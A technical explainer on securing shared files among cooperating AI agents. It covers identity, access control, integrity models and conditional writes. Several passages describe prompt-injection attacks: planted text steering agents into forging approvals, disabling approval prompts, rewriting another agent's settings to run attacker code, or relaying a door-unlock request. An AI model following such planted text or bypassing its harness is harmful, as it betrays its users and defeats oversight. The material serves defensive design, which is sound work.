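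To get a delegation token, the program has to send its own token along with Alice's. If it sends only Alice's, it can only get an impersonation token. Even when it sends both, the authorisation server decides whether the new token names both Alice and the program, so a developer who wants delegation has to configure the server for it. Alice's token can also contain a `may_act` field that lists who may act for her, which gives the server grounds to refuse anyone else.

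When one agent passes work to another, the token can hold the whole chain, with each earlier actor nested inside the next. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If Alice distrusts the researcher, a service still shouldn't refuse the coder's request just because the token names the researcher as an earlier actor. The authorisation server would have to refuse earlier, when the coder asks for the token.

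In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft standard from April, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to mark what kind of entity the actor is. A service may therefore be unable to tell whether the actor in a token is a person or an agent.

### Who vouches for an agent

Each chain starts with an assumption that the reader must make. In the theory of Lampson and colleagues, the reader assumes that a particular connection carried a particular message. The mechanisms below rest on different assumptions.

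| Mechanism | Who vouches for the identity | Where trust begins |
|---|---|---|
| Separate system accounts | The operating system | The administrator who creates the accounts, and the program that starts agents under them |
| Identity attested by the operating system | The kernel, the core of the operating system | The kernel of that machine |
| SPIFFE credential | The organisation's identity server | The server's root key, its registration rules, and the evidence it accepts about each machine |
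| Signed agent card | The holder of the signing key | The place where the reader got the matching public key |
| Key trusted on first sight | Nobody | The first message |

Separate accounts are the simplest to set up. An administrator creates accounts such as `agent-reviewer`, and the harness runs each agent's commands under that agent's account. The operating system then records a different owner for each agent's new files and can stop one agent from reading another's keys. But an account corresponds to a role, so yesterday's reviewer and today's look the same. An account on one machine also doesn't identify the agent on another.

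A program that receives messages over a local connection can look up through the kernel which process and account are at the other end, and the sender can't influence the result. Lampson and colleagues relied on this in their system, where the operating system labelled each message with the process that sent it. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes an operating system component that manages identities and credentials so that applications don't have to. A file on disk has no such sender label, so the receiving program has to record the sender when the message arrives.

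In *Your agents are isolated. Your shared state isn't*, Jongerius describes three agents that worked in separate directories but all wrote to the same store of passwords and keys outside those directories. Jongerius's system keeps a receipt for each action, naming the account the kernel reports rather than a name the agent chose. These receipts would distinguish the three agents only if each had its own account.

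SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running programs across many machines. It gives each program a name, such as `spiffe://example.org/reviewer`, and a credential that typically expires within hours. A program normally needs a credential to prove who it is, which makes it hard to issue the first one securely. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. SPIRE, the best-known implementation of SPIFFE, solves it with a helper program on each machine. When a process requests an identity, the helper finds out from the kernel which account the process runs under and which program file it came from. If these facts match rules that an administrator has registered, the helper passes on a credential from the central server. The server has already checked the machine itself, for example through a signed statement from the cloud provider.

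A thief can use a stolen SPIFFE credential only until it expires. But SPIFFE identifies processes, so if one harness process runs all three agents, they share an identity. The identity also doesn't show which user or task the process is working for, a limitation Surapani and colleagues note in such credentials generally. A developer would therefore need to combine it with something like a delegation token.

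Agent2Agent is a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different organisations could work together. Each agent has a *card*, a JSON file that gives its name, skills, web address and accepted ways of logging in. Its publisher can sign the card, and the signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the keyholder signed it. To know who the keyholder is, the reader has to get the public key from a source it already trusts. Otherwise, an attacker can publish a card in another company's name, sign it with a new key and supply the matching public key, and the signature will pass the check. The signature covers only the card, so any files the agent writes need their own signatures.

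Models may treat a signature as evidence of more than it proves. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested an agent that had to choose between two software packages. The description of one package falsely claimed that the other was no longer actively developed. The agent chose the package with the false claim in all 72 cases. When the researchers attached a valid signature, it still did so in 69. In half of those replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature showed only who had published the package.

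If nobody vouches for a key, a reader can accept the first key it sees under a given name and raise an alarm if the key later changes. Engineers call this *trust on first use*. Many people rely on it when they log in to a remote computer with SSH, which shows an unfamiliar key and asks whether to continue. It can catch an impostor who arrives after the real reviewer, but if the impostor arrives first, the reader accepts the impostor's key as the reviewer's and raises the alarm when the real reviewer appears.

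The method suits servers that keep the same key for years. Agents may exist for only a few minutes, so if each run has a new key, almost every key an agent sees is new to it. A new run also can't recognise an old key unless the harness keeps a list, and if the list is in the shared directory, the researcher can replace the reviewer's key with its own. It is safer for the harness to give the coder the reviewer's public key at the start, from a file that no agent can change.

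### Who holds the private key

Suppose the coder has the right public key for the reviewer, and the reviewer keeps the matching private key in a file it can read. Planted text could then steer the reviewer into signing an approval for code it has never seen, or into copying the key into a shared note. The signature on the false approval would be genuine. A hardware device can prevent anyone from copying the key, but the agent can still sign anything if it can send any text to the device.

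Giving each agent its own key doesn't reliably identify which agent signed something if they all run under one account. The blog post *co authored by is a lie* describes a developer's set-up with separate keys for several coding agents. It notes that any program running under the developer's account could read a key stored on disk and sign with it.

The harness can hold the key instead. The agent makes a `create` call as before, and the harness adds the run, role, path and time and signs them together with the text. The agent never handles the key, so it can't leak it, and it can't choose whose name goes into the signed record. Planted text can still lead the reviewer to write a bad approval, and the harness will sign that too. The signature correctly shows that run 41 wrote the approval as the reviewer, but it doesn't show that run 41 looked at the code.

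For this to work, the agent's commands must not be able to reach the key. If the agent's shell runs under the same account as the harness, it can probably read the harness's key file, and Zhong and colleagues found many reports of agents getting around a harness through the shell. Lampson and colleagues faced a similar problem with machines starting up, and wanted hardware that makes the machine's private key readable just after a reset, then hides it before the operating system takes over. Otherwise, any operating system the machine loaded could impersonate the others. Similarly, a harness that starts several agents should keep its key from all of them so that none can impersonate another.

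Even then, the person who runs the harness can forge any record. Alice may not mind, since the harness is hers, but a customer who wants evidence about her agents might. Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that the service receiving an agent's call should sign the record of it, because a log kept on the agent's side can omit actions or include false ones. This suits calls to outside services, but it wouldn't cover a file that one agent leaves for another on Alice's own disk, because no outside service receives it.

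### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of ten main risks for agentic applications. The risks include abuse of identities and privileges, and insecure communication between agents. OWASP advises keeping agents' identities separate and limiting permissions to one task and a short time.

NIST has published principles for agent identity, but not yet a practical guide. Its work began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations identify, authorise and audit their agents, and how they limit prompt injection. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*,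 NIST also asked in the paper whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a single task, which is close to the choice between a role and a run. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* reports that the standards considered in the paper include OAuth and SPIFFE.

In a post that August, NIST said many of the security problems with agents are ones that identity management has had for decades. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes its warnings against sharing credentials, relying on tokens that never change, granting overly broad access and asking people for too many approvals. People who get constant requests may start to approve them without looking.

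On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets for AI agent identity and authorisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. The tenets also distinguish what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try.

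More than 600 responses to the concept paper helped to shape the tenets. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. In November 2026, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI.)

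## Authorisation: who may write to which file

The harness's log can show that run 41 wrote `review.md` as the reviewer, but it doesn't stop the researcher from writing to the file too. To prevent that, Alice needs rules about which files each agent may write to, and software that enforces them.

An *access matrix* sets out such rules as a table, with a row for each principal, a column for each file or group of files, and the permitted actions in each cell. Suppose the project consists of the researcher's notes, the code, the reviews, and the instructions and settings that the harness loads for each agent. If all three agents run under Alice's account, the matrix looks like this:

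| | `notes.md` | `src/` (code) | `review.md` | Instructions and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Coder | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Reviewer | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Alice | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |

Prompts can tell each agent to keep to its own files, but the operating system checks only the account, so it allows every write. If Alice creates a separate account for each agent, she can give each one only the permissions its job requires:

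| | `notes.md` | `src/` (code) | `review.md` | Instructions and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | read, write | read | read | read |
| Coder | read | read, write | read | read |
| Reviewer | read | read | read, write | read |
| Alice | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |

If a web page manipulates the researcher agent into trying to write an approval, the operating system now blocks the write. The coder agent can't write a missing approval itself, and no agent can change another's instructions.

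Other attacks still work. The reviewer reads the notes and the code, so text planted in either can steer it into writing an approval, which the matrix permits. The researcher can put a fake review in `notes.md`, and the coder may mistake it for the real one. The coder can also call the release tool without reading `review.md`, because the matrix doesn't cover releases.

On Linux and macOS, Alice also has to set permissions on directories, because deleting or renaming a file requires permission to write to its directory, not to the file. If all the agents can write to the directory that contains `review.md`, the researcher can delete the file and create a new one with the same name, even though it can't edit the original. The simplest solution is to keep reviews in a directory that only the reviewer and Alice can write to.

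### What current systems allow by default

Claude Code's agent teams are off by default, and users turn them on with a setting. According to Claude Almanac's *Agent Teams*, an unofficial guide, the team's configuration, task list and mailboxes are under `.claude` in the user's home directory. snowan's *How Claude Code Agent Teams Actually Works*, an outsider's reconstruction of the system, reports that sending a message adds an entry to the recipient's mailbox file. A team member with a shell could therefore write to another member's mailbox without using the messaging tool, unless the user adds a sandbox that prevents it.

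The locks on the task list don't prevent this kind of write. On Linux and macOS, file locks are *advisory*, meaning they only work between programs that check for them. An ordinary shell command doesn't check, so it can change a task file while the harness has it locked. Windows can enforce a lock against every program, but only until the lock is released.

In tests on Linux, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) found that OpenAI's Codex ran by default in a sandbox that let it write to the project's files but not to its own configuration directory. Claude Code had no sandbox by default and relied on asking the user before sensitive steps. Neither default stops two agents in the same project from editing each other's files.

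*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports that an agent in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run continuously, has unrestricted use of its machine's shell and file system. It can also rewrite its own instruction files, which the harness adds to its context at every turn. Maiti describes the security of nine such agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's configuration file contained all its stored credentials and had mode 664, which lets any account on the machine read the file and any account in the file's group write to it. Maiti's remedy is to run each agent in its own sandboxed container, so that a compromised agent can't reach the others' files.

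LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, are libraries for building systems of agents. The agents normally run inside one program and share its permissions, so a developer who wants separate write permissions or file locks has to add them. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) review several memory systems, including AutoGen's and LangMem, a memory library from the company behind LangGraph. They conclude that most were designed for a single agent and put few limits on access. Some of the team work for a company that sells an alternative, but the conclusion fits how these libraries work.

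### Why editing an agent's instructions amounts to controlling it

An agent that can edit another agent's instructions can direct it to do anything its permissions allow. Settings files can be even more useful to an attacker because they determine which commands an agent may run without asking the user. They also often list *MCP servers*, programs that give an agent extra tools. The harness launches the listed programs at startup, so an attacker who adds an entry can run code without having to manipulate the model.

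Alice therefore can't read an agent's real powers from its row of the matrix alone. She has to add the rows of every agent whose instructions or settings it can write, then the rows of the agents that those agents can control in the same way, and so on. If W(*b*) is the set of files that agent *b* can write, and C(*a*) contains *a* and every agent it can control through such steps, then the files *a* can in effect write are:

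E(a) = the union of W(b) for every b in C(a)

For example, if Alice lets the coder edit the reviewer's instructions to fix a typo, the coder can then produce approvals, even though the permissions on `review.md` have not changed.

In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of flaws in coding agents, including several agents that could change their own settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog, describes how planted text could make Copilot turn off the prompts that asked the user to approve its actions. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph promptly fixed a similar flaw in its agent Amp. Amazon's coding tool Kiro could also edit its own settings. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes a fix that made Kiro ask the user first,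 but only in its supervised mode.

These fixes restricted what an agent could do to its own settings. That September, Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* showed how an attacker could get around them when a developer uses two agents on one project. The attacker plants text that gets Copilot to edit Claude Code's settings, which Copilot can still write to. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads the changed settings and runs the attacker's program. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings. Microsoft decided the demonstration wasn't severe enough to need an immediate fix, though it might improve its protections later.

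The attack still worked when Kaplan tried it on Claude Code and Codex in March 2026. Each agent generally refused to weaken its own settings but would weaken the other's. The agents usually recognised the attack when both requests were in one file, but they complied when each saw only the request to weaken the other's settings. Each agent was a *confused deputy*, a program that has permissions an attacker lacks and uses them on the attacker's behalf.

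Both products let an administrator put security settings outside the project, where project files can't override them. Kaplan points out that this protection is off by default and that someone has to set it up for each agent. Rehberger recommends that agents at least ask before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot, since developer tools often keep their settings there.

It is hard to list every dangerous file, so it is safer to list the places where an agent may write and refuse everything else. In June 2026, ten months after the first Kiro fix, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) disclosed that Kiro's file-writing tool could still write to files that run commands automatically when someone opens a folder. AWS fixed this in version 0.11. According to Vaughan (2026), Kiro 0.11.130 asks for approval before writing to certain protected paths, including its tool-server settings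 and Git's directory. But a developer may later add a tool that keeps its settings outside those paths.

### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the general form of this advice in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. The reviewer needs to read the code, run its tests and write `review.md`, but it doesn't need to edit the code. It also needs a scratch directory, because tests often create temporary files. It needs write access to `review.md` only while a review is open, so the harness could grant this access when Alice requests a review and withdraw it when the reviewer finishes.

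This is harder for agents than for ordinary programs because nobody knows exactly what an open-ended task will require. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define *privilege escalation* as any action outside the minimal set needed for the user's request. If *q* is the request, *T*<sub>q</sub> the minimal set and *τ* an action, escalation occurs when:

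τ ∉ T<sub>q</sub>

They acknowledge that *T*<sub>q</sub> is often unknown in advance. A developer has to estimate it, and if the estimate is too narrow, the constant approval requests that NIST warned about will interrupt legitimate work.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system should check every access, a principle called *complete mediation*. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by recommending an authorisation decision at each tool call, rather than a broad permission at the start. For files, the check has to cover both the shell and the file-writing tool, as the operating system's permissions do.

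### Biba's integrity rules

Least privilege limits what each agent can do, but it doesn't take account of what the agent has read. Kenneth Biba's 1977 report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* gives every program and file an integrity level, which indicates how far others can rely on it. If *i*(*x*) is the level of *x*, Biba's strict policy has two main rules:

- A program *s* may read a file *o* only if i(o) ≥ i(s).
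- A program *s* may write to a file *o* only if i(s) ≥ i(o).

Together, these rules prevent unreliable material from reaching more reliable files. Web pages have a low level because anyone can publish one. The researcher reads them, so it and its notes must also have a low level. `review.md` has a high level because it can trigger a release. The researcher therefore can't write an approval there, even if it reads a web page with instructions to do so.

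The rules also prevent the reviewer from doing its job. If the coder reads the researcher's notes, the coder and its code must have a low level. A reviewer with a high level can't read that code, and one with a low level can't write to `review.md`. Biba described a more flexible policy in which a program can read anything but drops to the lowest level it has read. Under that policy, the reviewer would lose the right to approve the code as soon as it opened the file.

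The restriction is there because text in the code can steer the reviewer. But the reviewer has to read unreliable material to do its job, so Alice needs a controlled way to let something with a low level affect a file with a high one.

### Clark and Wilson's controlled transactions

David Clark and David Wilson based the model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) on how businesses protect their accounts. A clerk records a payment through a procedure that checks the entry and keeps the books balanced, rather than editing the ledger freely. In the model, important data can change only through approved programs called *transformation procedures*. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. A procedure that accepts unreliable input must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

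To apply this to `review.md`, Alice would remove every agent's permission to write to the file and create a small program called `approve`, which runs under its own account. One entry in the system's list would be:

(reviewer, `approve`, `review.md`)

To approve a release, the reviewer calls `approve` with the release number. The program uses the harness's records to confirm that the caller holds the reviewer role and didn't write the code. It then checks that the release exists and its tests have passed, adds the approval to `review.md`, and records the action in a log that agents can't change.

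The reviewer can still make a bad decision, on its own or because of planted text, but it can no longer approve a release whose tests failed or erase an earlier rejection. Clark and Wilson also separated duties, so that whoever certifies a procedure can't run it. For Alice, this means no agent may edit `approve` or its list of permitted callers, because if the coder could edit either, it could approve its own work.

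### Mandatory access control for agents

Under ordinary file permissions, a file's owner can change who has access to it. If the reviewer's account owns `review.md`, planted text could steer the reviewer into letting everyone write to the file. *Mandatory access control* prevents this because the system sets access rules that users and agents can't change.

Ji and colleagues apply the idea to tool calls with a system called SEAgent. In one attack they demonstrate, a user has installed a search agent from an outside source. The agent has hidden instructions to ask another agent to unlock the front door before each search. It has no access to the lock, but it sends a message to every agent in the system, and the trusted agent that controls the lock opens the door. The attack worked on a version of AutoGen, and they also demonstrated it on other multi-agent systems.

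SEAgent gives each agent, tool and database fixed labels. An agent's integrity label is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", and a tool's labels include how sensitive its effects are. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves between them. Before a tool call goes ahead, it compares the path leading to the call with a set of policies. The policy against the door attack is, in essence:

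Deny agent A → ... → tool B, if A is unfiltered and B has more than low sensitivity.

The dots stand for any steps in between, so the rule still applies if the request passes through the lock agent. SEAgent decides without a language model, so planted text can't make it allow the call.

On InjecAgent, a standard set of attacks, an unprotected agent carried out 50% to 80% of the attacks planted in a database it searched, depending on the type of harm. IsolateGPT, one of the defences that Choi and colleagues tested, still let 43% to 55% through when its planning component read the database. SEAgent blocked them all, and on AgentDojo, which plants instructions in tool results, it reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to 0%.

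These zeros depend on correct labels. Ji and colleagues used a language model to suggest the labels, which people then corrected. Every attack in the tests could succeed only through an action that the policies forbade. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no policy, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access unless a rule permits it.

In one test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent blocked no tasks that needed one or two tools and two tasks (5.13%) that needed three or more. In both blocked tasks, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would solve this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant text in an article and SEAgent would treat it as trusted.

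There is less evidence on how SEAgent performs when several agents work together. Ji and colleagues show how it stops the door attack, but they had no large set of multi-agent attacks to test it against. They also ran a multi-agent benchmark of ordinary tasks, but with no labels or policies in place, so it measured speed and task completion but not whether the policies interfere with the tasks.

SEAgent's graph also has no link between an agent that writes a file and one that reads it later. If the researcher saves text from a web page in `notes.md` and the coder opens the file, the graph shows only that the coder used a tool to read a local file. The policy against planted text in tool results covers only external sources, so it wouldn't apply. A developer could label the whole shared directory as an unfiltered database, but then reading `review.md` would itself block the release. The policy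 language can match file paths, so the developer could make an exception for `review.md`, but that would be safe only if separate permissions already controlled who could write to it.

### Permissions on shared memory

A memory service can attach permissions to each record instead of to a whole file. Margalit and colleagues describe one called MemClaw, in which agents belong to groups called *fleets*, and all of one customer's fleets form a *tenant*. When an agent sends a request with its own key, the service looks up which agent the key belongs to and replaces any agent name in the request with that agent's name.

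Each agent also has a trust level. At level 0 it can only read, at level 1 it can write within its own fleet, at level 2 it can read other fleets' records, and at level 3 it can write to them. Each record has a *scope*, which sets who may read it. Margalit and colleagues state the requirement for reading as a formula. If *w* is a record with scope *s*, *r* is the set of records returned to agent *a*, and *G* is the set of access rules, then:

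w ∈ r ⟹ auth(a, s, G)

auth(*a*, *s*, *G*) means that the rules allow the agent to see records with that scope. The requirement must hold however the agent requests the record.

On 30 May 2026, Margalit and colleagues found that a level 1 agent could read another fleet's record by requesting it by ID number. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code that handled requests by ID checked only the tenant and ignored the agent's fleet and trust level. The operators fixed this the next day. In a new test, all 36 attempts by level 1 agents to read another fleet's records failed, while all 36 by level 2 agents, which are allowed to read them, succeeded.

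Of 164 searches filtered to one fleet, 72 returned a record from another fleet. A search filter therefore can't replace an access rule. The searches used a key that covers the whole tenant, so these results don't show that an agent exceeded its permissions.

The experiments tested forbidden reading but not forbidden writing, such as a level 1 agent writing to another fleet. Margalit and colleagues also tested their own service, though they published the faults they found, along with their logs and testing software.

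When MemClaw accepted two records that disagreed about the same fact, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. This works well for a customer's new address, but for an approval, a developer would also need a rule about whose records can replace whose. Otherwise, the researcher could overturn the reviewer's rejection by writing a later record.

### When agents need to change the same file

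Strict permissions can hinder useful work. In MemClaw, an agent needs level 3 to transfer a record to another agent, even within its own fleet, and Margalit and colleagues argue that this is too strict for ordinary sharing. Agents that work together often need to update the same plan or task list, so a developer might conclude that they all need write permission.

They need a way to contribute to the file, but they can do that without writing to it directly. Each agent can write proposals in its own directory, which the others can only read, and a separate program can merge them:

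1. The coder writes a proposed change to the plan in its own directory.
2. The merge program copies the proposal and identifies the coder from the directory it came from.
3. It checks that the coder may change those parts of the plan, and that the proposal was based on the current version.
4. It updates the shared plan, or rejects the proposal and tells the coder why.

Many software teams already work this way with Git. Developers propose changes on separate branches and merge them into the main version only after the required checks pass. This approach would also suit `arch.json`, the shared plan that four agents update in turn in the system by Jiang and colleagues. The merge program could let the coding agent add the start-up script but reject any change that agent made to the original design. For task lists, the program could let any agent claim a free task but allow only that agent to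 mark the task completed.

The extra step means that an agent has to redo any proposal based on an old version, and a developer has to decide which role may change what. The check works best on structured data. It can confirm that the coder changed only the "script" field, but not that a new paragraph in a report is true. A developer could use a language model to merge free text, but text planted in a proposal might then steer the model that writes the shared version. It is safer to give each section of the report one writer and have ordinary software join the sections.

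Some files don't need this much protection. If three agents use a page to collect ideas, and nothing treats the page as an instruction or an approval, letting all three write to it may be worth the risk. The plan and the task list need more protection because other agents act on them.

The merge program can write to every shared file, so no agent should be able to edit its code or settings. The program also has to merge the same copy of a proposal that it checked. If it reread the original file for the merge, the coder could have changed the text since the check.

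## Integrity: whether a file has changed since it was written or approved

Permissions limit which agents can change `review.md`, but they don't show a reader whether anyone has changed it. An administrator may set the permissions wrongly, and an agent that is allowed to write to the file can still damage it by accident.

### Four kinds of damage

Suppose two runs of the reviewer, 41 and 42, open `review.md` at the same time. Run 41 adds an objection to the login code and saves the file. Run 42, still working from the text it read earlier, adds a comment about spelling and saves the whole file, which erases the objection. Database engineers call this a *lost update*. Both runs had permission to write, and the removal was accidental.

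Unauthorised alteration is the more familiar problem, as when the coder changes "rejected" to "approved". *Rollback*, which means replacing a file with an older version, doesn't require false text. If the reviewer approves a release on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, anyone who copies Monday's file back on Wednesday restores an approval that the reviewer really wrote.

Rules that require a file to be present are safer than rules that require one to be absent, because files can be deleted. If the coder releases only when it finds an approval, a missing file stops the release. If it releases unless it finds an objection, deleting the objection has the same effect as forging an approval.

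### Hashes and keys

A *hash* is a short value computed from data, like the digest that Lampson and colleagues used to identify a program. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has yet found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose the reviewer stores a hash in the same directory as `review.md`, so that readers can check the file. If H is the hash function, an agent that can write to the directory can defeat the check as follows:

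1. The reviewer writes a text *m* containing "status: rejected" and stores *h* = H(*m*) beside it.
2. The coder replaces the text with *m*′, which contains "status: approved".
3. The coder computes *h*′ = H(*m*′) and writes it over *h*.
4. The release program computes H(*m*′), finds that it equals *h*′, and accepts the file.

Without step 3, the check would have caught the change. It would also catch an interrupted copy that loses the last line of the file. But computing a hash requires no secret, so a hash gives no protection against an agent that can overwrite it.

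The harness can fix this by keeping *h* in its own log. The coder can still carry out steps 2 and 3, but the release program now compares H(*m*′) with the harness's copy of *h*, and the two differ.

A key also fixes it. A *message authentication code* is a value computed from the text and a secret key *k*:

t = MAC(k, m)

Without *k*, the coder can't produce a valid code for *m*′. But a reader checks a code by recomputing it with the same key, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. If the coder has *k* to check the reviewer's approvals, it can also forge them. Message authentication codes therefore work best when a single program, such as the harness, both writes and checks them.

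A *digital signature* uses two keys. The writer signs with a private key, and the reader checks with the matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = valid or invalid

The coder can now check approvals, but it can't forge them unless it can reach the private key, so the harness should hold that key.

Keys don't stop a rollback, in which someone replaces a file with an older signed version. An approval signed on Monday still has a valid signature on Wednesday, even if the reviewer has since replaced it. The reviewer could include a version number in the signed text, but that helps only if the reader knows the latest number from another source. Keys don't reveal a deletion either, because whoever deletes the file can delete its signature too.

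### Hash-chained logs

A log can record what happened to a file over time, provided nobody can quietly edit the log. In a *hash-chained log*, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. If *e*(*n*) is entry *n*:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), e(n))

Changing entry 3 changes *h*(3), which changes *h*(4) and every later hash. Git links the changes in a project's history in this way.

The chain has the same weakness as the hash stored beside `review.md`. An agent that can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, and an agent that cuts off the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check. To detect either change, a reader needs only the latest hash, as long as it comes from somewhere the agent can't write.

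The table assumes that the harness keeps the plain hash and the log's latest hash out of the agents' reach. It also assumes that each log entry includes the hash of the file's new text.

| Tool | Accidental overwriting | Unauthorised alteration | Older version | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Not detected, because the harness records a new hash after each permitted write | Detected | Detected, if the hash is for the latest version | Detected, because the hash remains |
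| Message authentication code | Not detected, because the new text has a valid code | Detected, unless the agent has the key | Not detected | Not detected |
| Digital signature | Not detected, because the new text has a valid signature | Detected, unless the agent has the key or gets its holder to sign | Not detected | Not detected |
| Hash-chained log | Shows both writes, but only afterwards | Detected | Detected | Detected |

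The plain hash detects more changes than a signature does because it identifies the text that should be in the file now. A signature shows only that the keyholder signed the text at some point. But a signature can accompany the file, so a reader on another machine can check it without contacting Alice's harness.

### Refusing writes that start from an old version

None of these tools prevents run 42 from erasing the objection. A *conditional write* does. Each file has a version number, and a writer has to state which version it started from:

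1. Runs 41 and 42 both read version 7 of `review.md`.
2. Run 41 sends its new text with "expected version: 7". The harness confirms that version 7 is current, saves the text and numbers it version 8.
3. Run 42 sends its text, also with "expected version: 7". The harness refuses it because version 8 exists.
4. Run 42 reads version 8, which includes the objection, adds its comment and sends the result with "expected version: 8".

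The harness has to compare the numbers and save the text in one step that no other write can interrupt, or both runs could pass the comparison before either one saves. The method protects only against accidents, because an agent can still deliberately remove the objection by reading version 8 and writing a version 9 without it.

Databases have worked this way for decades, but agents need it more than most programs do. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model may think for seconds or minutes between reading a file and writing one, while tool calls take milliseconds. Other agents can change the file it read during that time. In their example, one agent writes code that calls a function in `utils.py` while another agent renames the function. Both agents do their tasks correctly, but the program no longer works.

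Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran many agents on one project and had them coordinate through a shared file. It first used a lock to control who could update the file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents often held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Some also updated the file without taking the lock. Refusing a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it was simpler and more reliable, but agents still avoided difficult tasks. To fix that, Cursor had to assign planning to some agents and execution to others.

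A conditional write on one file wouldn't have saved the program in the `utils.py` example, because the two agents wrote to different files. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built a system called STORM that also checks the other files an agent has read. Let *S* be the set of files the agent has read, each with the version it saw. STORM accepts a write only if:

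for every file g in S, version seen(g) = current version(g)

When STORM refuses a write, it returns the file's current text, the changes since the agent last read it and a list of any other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 software repositories in which agents had to write code that passed the existing tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM's average pass rate was 82.5%. The average was 63.8% when each agent had its own copy of the project and the team merged the copies at the end, 65.4% when agents were only told to stay out of each other's files, which they often ignored, and 66.4% when one agent worked alone. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM also beat separate copies, but a single agent had a slightly higher average than STORM.

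STORM also has agents comment each block of code with its author and purpose. The agents type the names themselves, so each name is a claim about who wrote the block, like the author line in `review.md`.

Refusing a write can waste several minutes of a model's work. Lyu and Zhang (2026) found in *CoAgent* that locks and refused writes lost nearly all the time agents saved by working in parallel. Their system lets the write go ahead and tells the affected agent about the conflict, and that agent decides what to repair. On ten workloads with frequent conflicts, this was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and its accuracy was within 5% of theirs. Liu and colleagues gave each agent its own set of files, so conflicts were probably rarer in their tests, which may explain why refusals wasted less time.

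A developer might reasonably leave the repair to the agent for a shared plan, but refusing the write is safer for approvals. A lost objection can lead to a faulty release, and a reviewer can redo a short file with little effort.

### The gap between checking and using

Suppose the reviewer reads the code at 10:00 and approves it, the coder changes the code at 10:05, and the release goes out at 10:10. `review.md` passes every check in the table, but nothing in it identifies which version of the code the reviewer saw.

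A *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw occurs when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts as if the check still applied. Agents are prone to this flaw because whatever they read stays in the context window as it was when they read it. A model may act on a file two hundred rounds after opening it, with no sign in its context that the file on disk has since changed.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of the problem in agents. Lilienthal and Hong took the 66 office tasks in AgentDojo that needed at least two tool calls and contained no planted instructions. They reviewed the tasks by hand and judged that 56 had a possible flaw, because one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it staying the same.

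They then tried three defences on a GPT-4o agent. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans. It assessed each pair using only the tools' descriptions, not the user's request.

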